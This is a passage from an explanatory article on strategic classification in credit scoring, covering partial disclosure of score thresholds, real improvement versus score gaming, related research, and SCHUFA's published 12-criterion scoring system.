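| Nothing | 120 to 123 don't buy enough points and are declined | 4 |
| "The threshold is not 120" | Nobody | 0 |

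With the partial statement, thresholds of 130 and 140 are equally likely. Someone at 120 can pay $200 to reach 130 for an even chance of something worth $400, so on average they break even. Someone at 119 would have to pay $220 for the same chance, so they do not. The remaining uncertainty deters unreliable applicants, while ruling out a threshold of 120 stops reliable ones from assuming their scores are already high enough.

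The example was built to come out this way. A real lender would find it hard to do the same, because it would have to know what people believe and how hard each change would be for them. Cohen and colleagues prove that even working out an applicant's best response is intractable in general, although there are efficient methods for linear rules. If people can query the service, they also won't stay uncertain for long.

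Shao, Xie and Yang's *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models repeated decisions in which people don't know the current rule and respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. The deployer can then make many times more mistakes than if it had published each rule. A lender that changes its weights often to frustrate attackers risks the same problem, because its honest applicants will also be working from old information.

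### Better borrowers or better scores

All these models assume that changing a feature does not improve the person's real standing. That is true of A's higher credit limit, but if she pays off $3,200 from her salary, she has less debt and will probably find the new loan easier to repay. Either change leaves 72 per cent of her credit unused and earns her 32 points. A lender that published its rule would want more applicants to pay down debt and fewer to raise their limits.

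The lender can encourage this by changing what it scores. If the scorecard used the amount owed instead of the percentage of credit unused, a higher limit would not raise the score. A could still borrow from her brother for a week and pay him back after the decision, so the lender might use her average balance over six months. Each change makes the rule safer to publish because the score more closely measures what the lender wants to know.

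Verification doesn't solve this problem, because it stops lies but not changes that are true and irrelevant. A's higher limit, for example, is real and appears correctly in her credit file.

Telling the two apart requires knowing what causes repayment, but ordinary training data show only what correlates with it. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) argue in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that designing a rule that rewards real improvement is at least as hard as finding these causes. Years in a job may predict repayment because steady people stay longer. If so, persuading a restless person to stay another year might raise the score without making the loan safer.

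### SCHUFA's published points

The OpenSCHUFA campaign once tried to study SCHUFA's scoring formula from donated records. In 2026 SCHUFA moved to a score that people can calculate themselves, because they can see how many points they receive for each of 12 published criteria and add them up. The score runs from 100 to 999, and the criteria include past payment problems, the age of a person's oldest credit card, the time at the current address and recent enquiries. FICO gives US borrowers only rough weights for each category, with about 35 per cent for payment history and 30 per cent for amounts owed.

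SCHUFA is in a good position to publish its scoring formula. Much of its data comes from banks and other businesses, so people can't invent an old credit card account, and they can improve their scores on several criteria only by waiting. A rival could copy the points table but not the records of millions of people, which suggests that much of the commercial value lies in the records. Publishing the formula also wouldn't reveal what score each bank requires or what else it considers.

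Some of the criteria still encourage changes that affect only the score, such as keeping an old credit card that is never used or putting off an address change after moving. Someone who moves for a better job may lose points just as their finances improve. The old score may have created the same incentives, but people couldn't see them as clearly.

A real test would compare how well the score predicts missed payments before and after publication. That will take years, because defaults take time to appear. The result will also be hard to interpret, because SCHUFA changed the formula when it published it. If predictions get worse, the cause could be gaming or the new formula's use of only 12 criteria.
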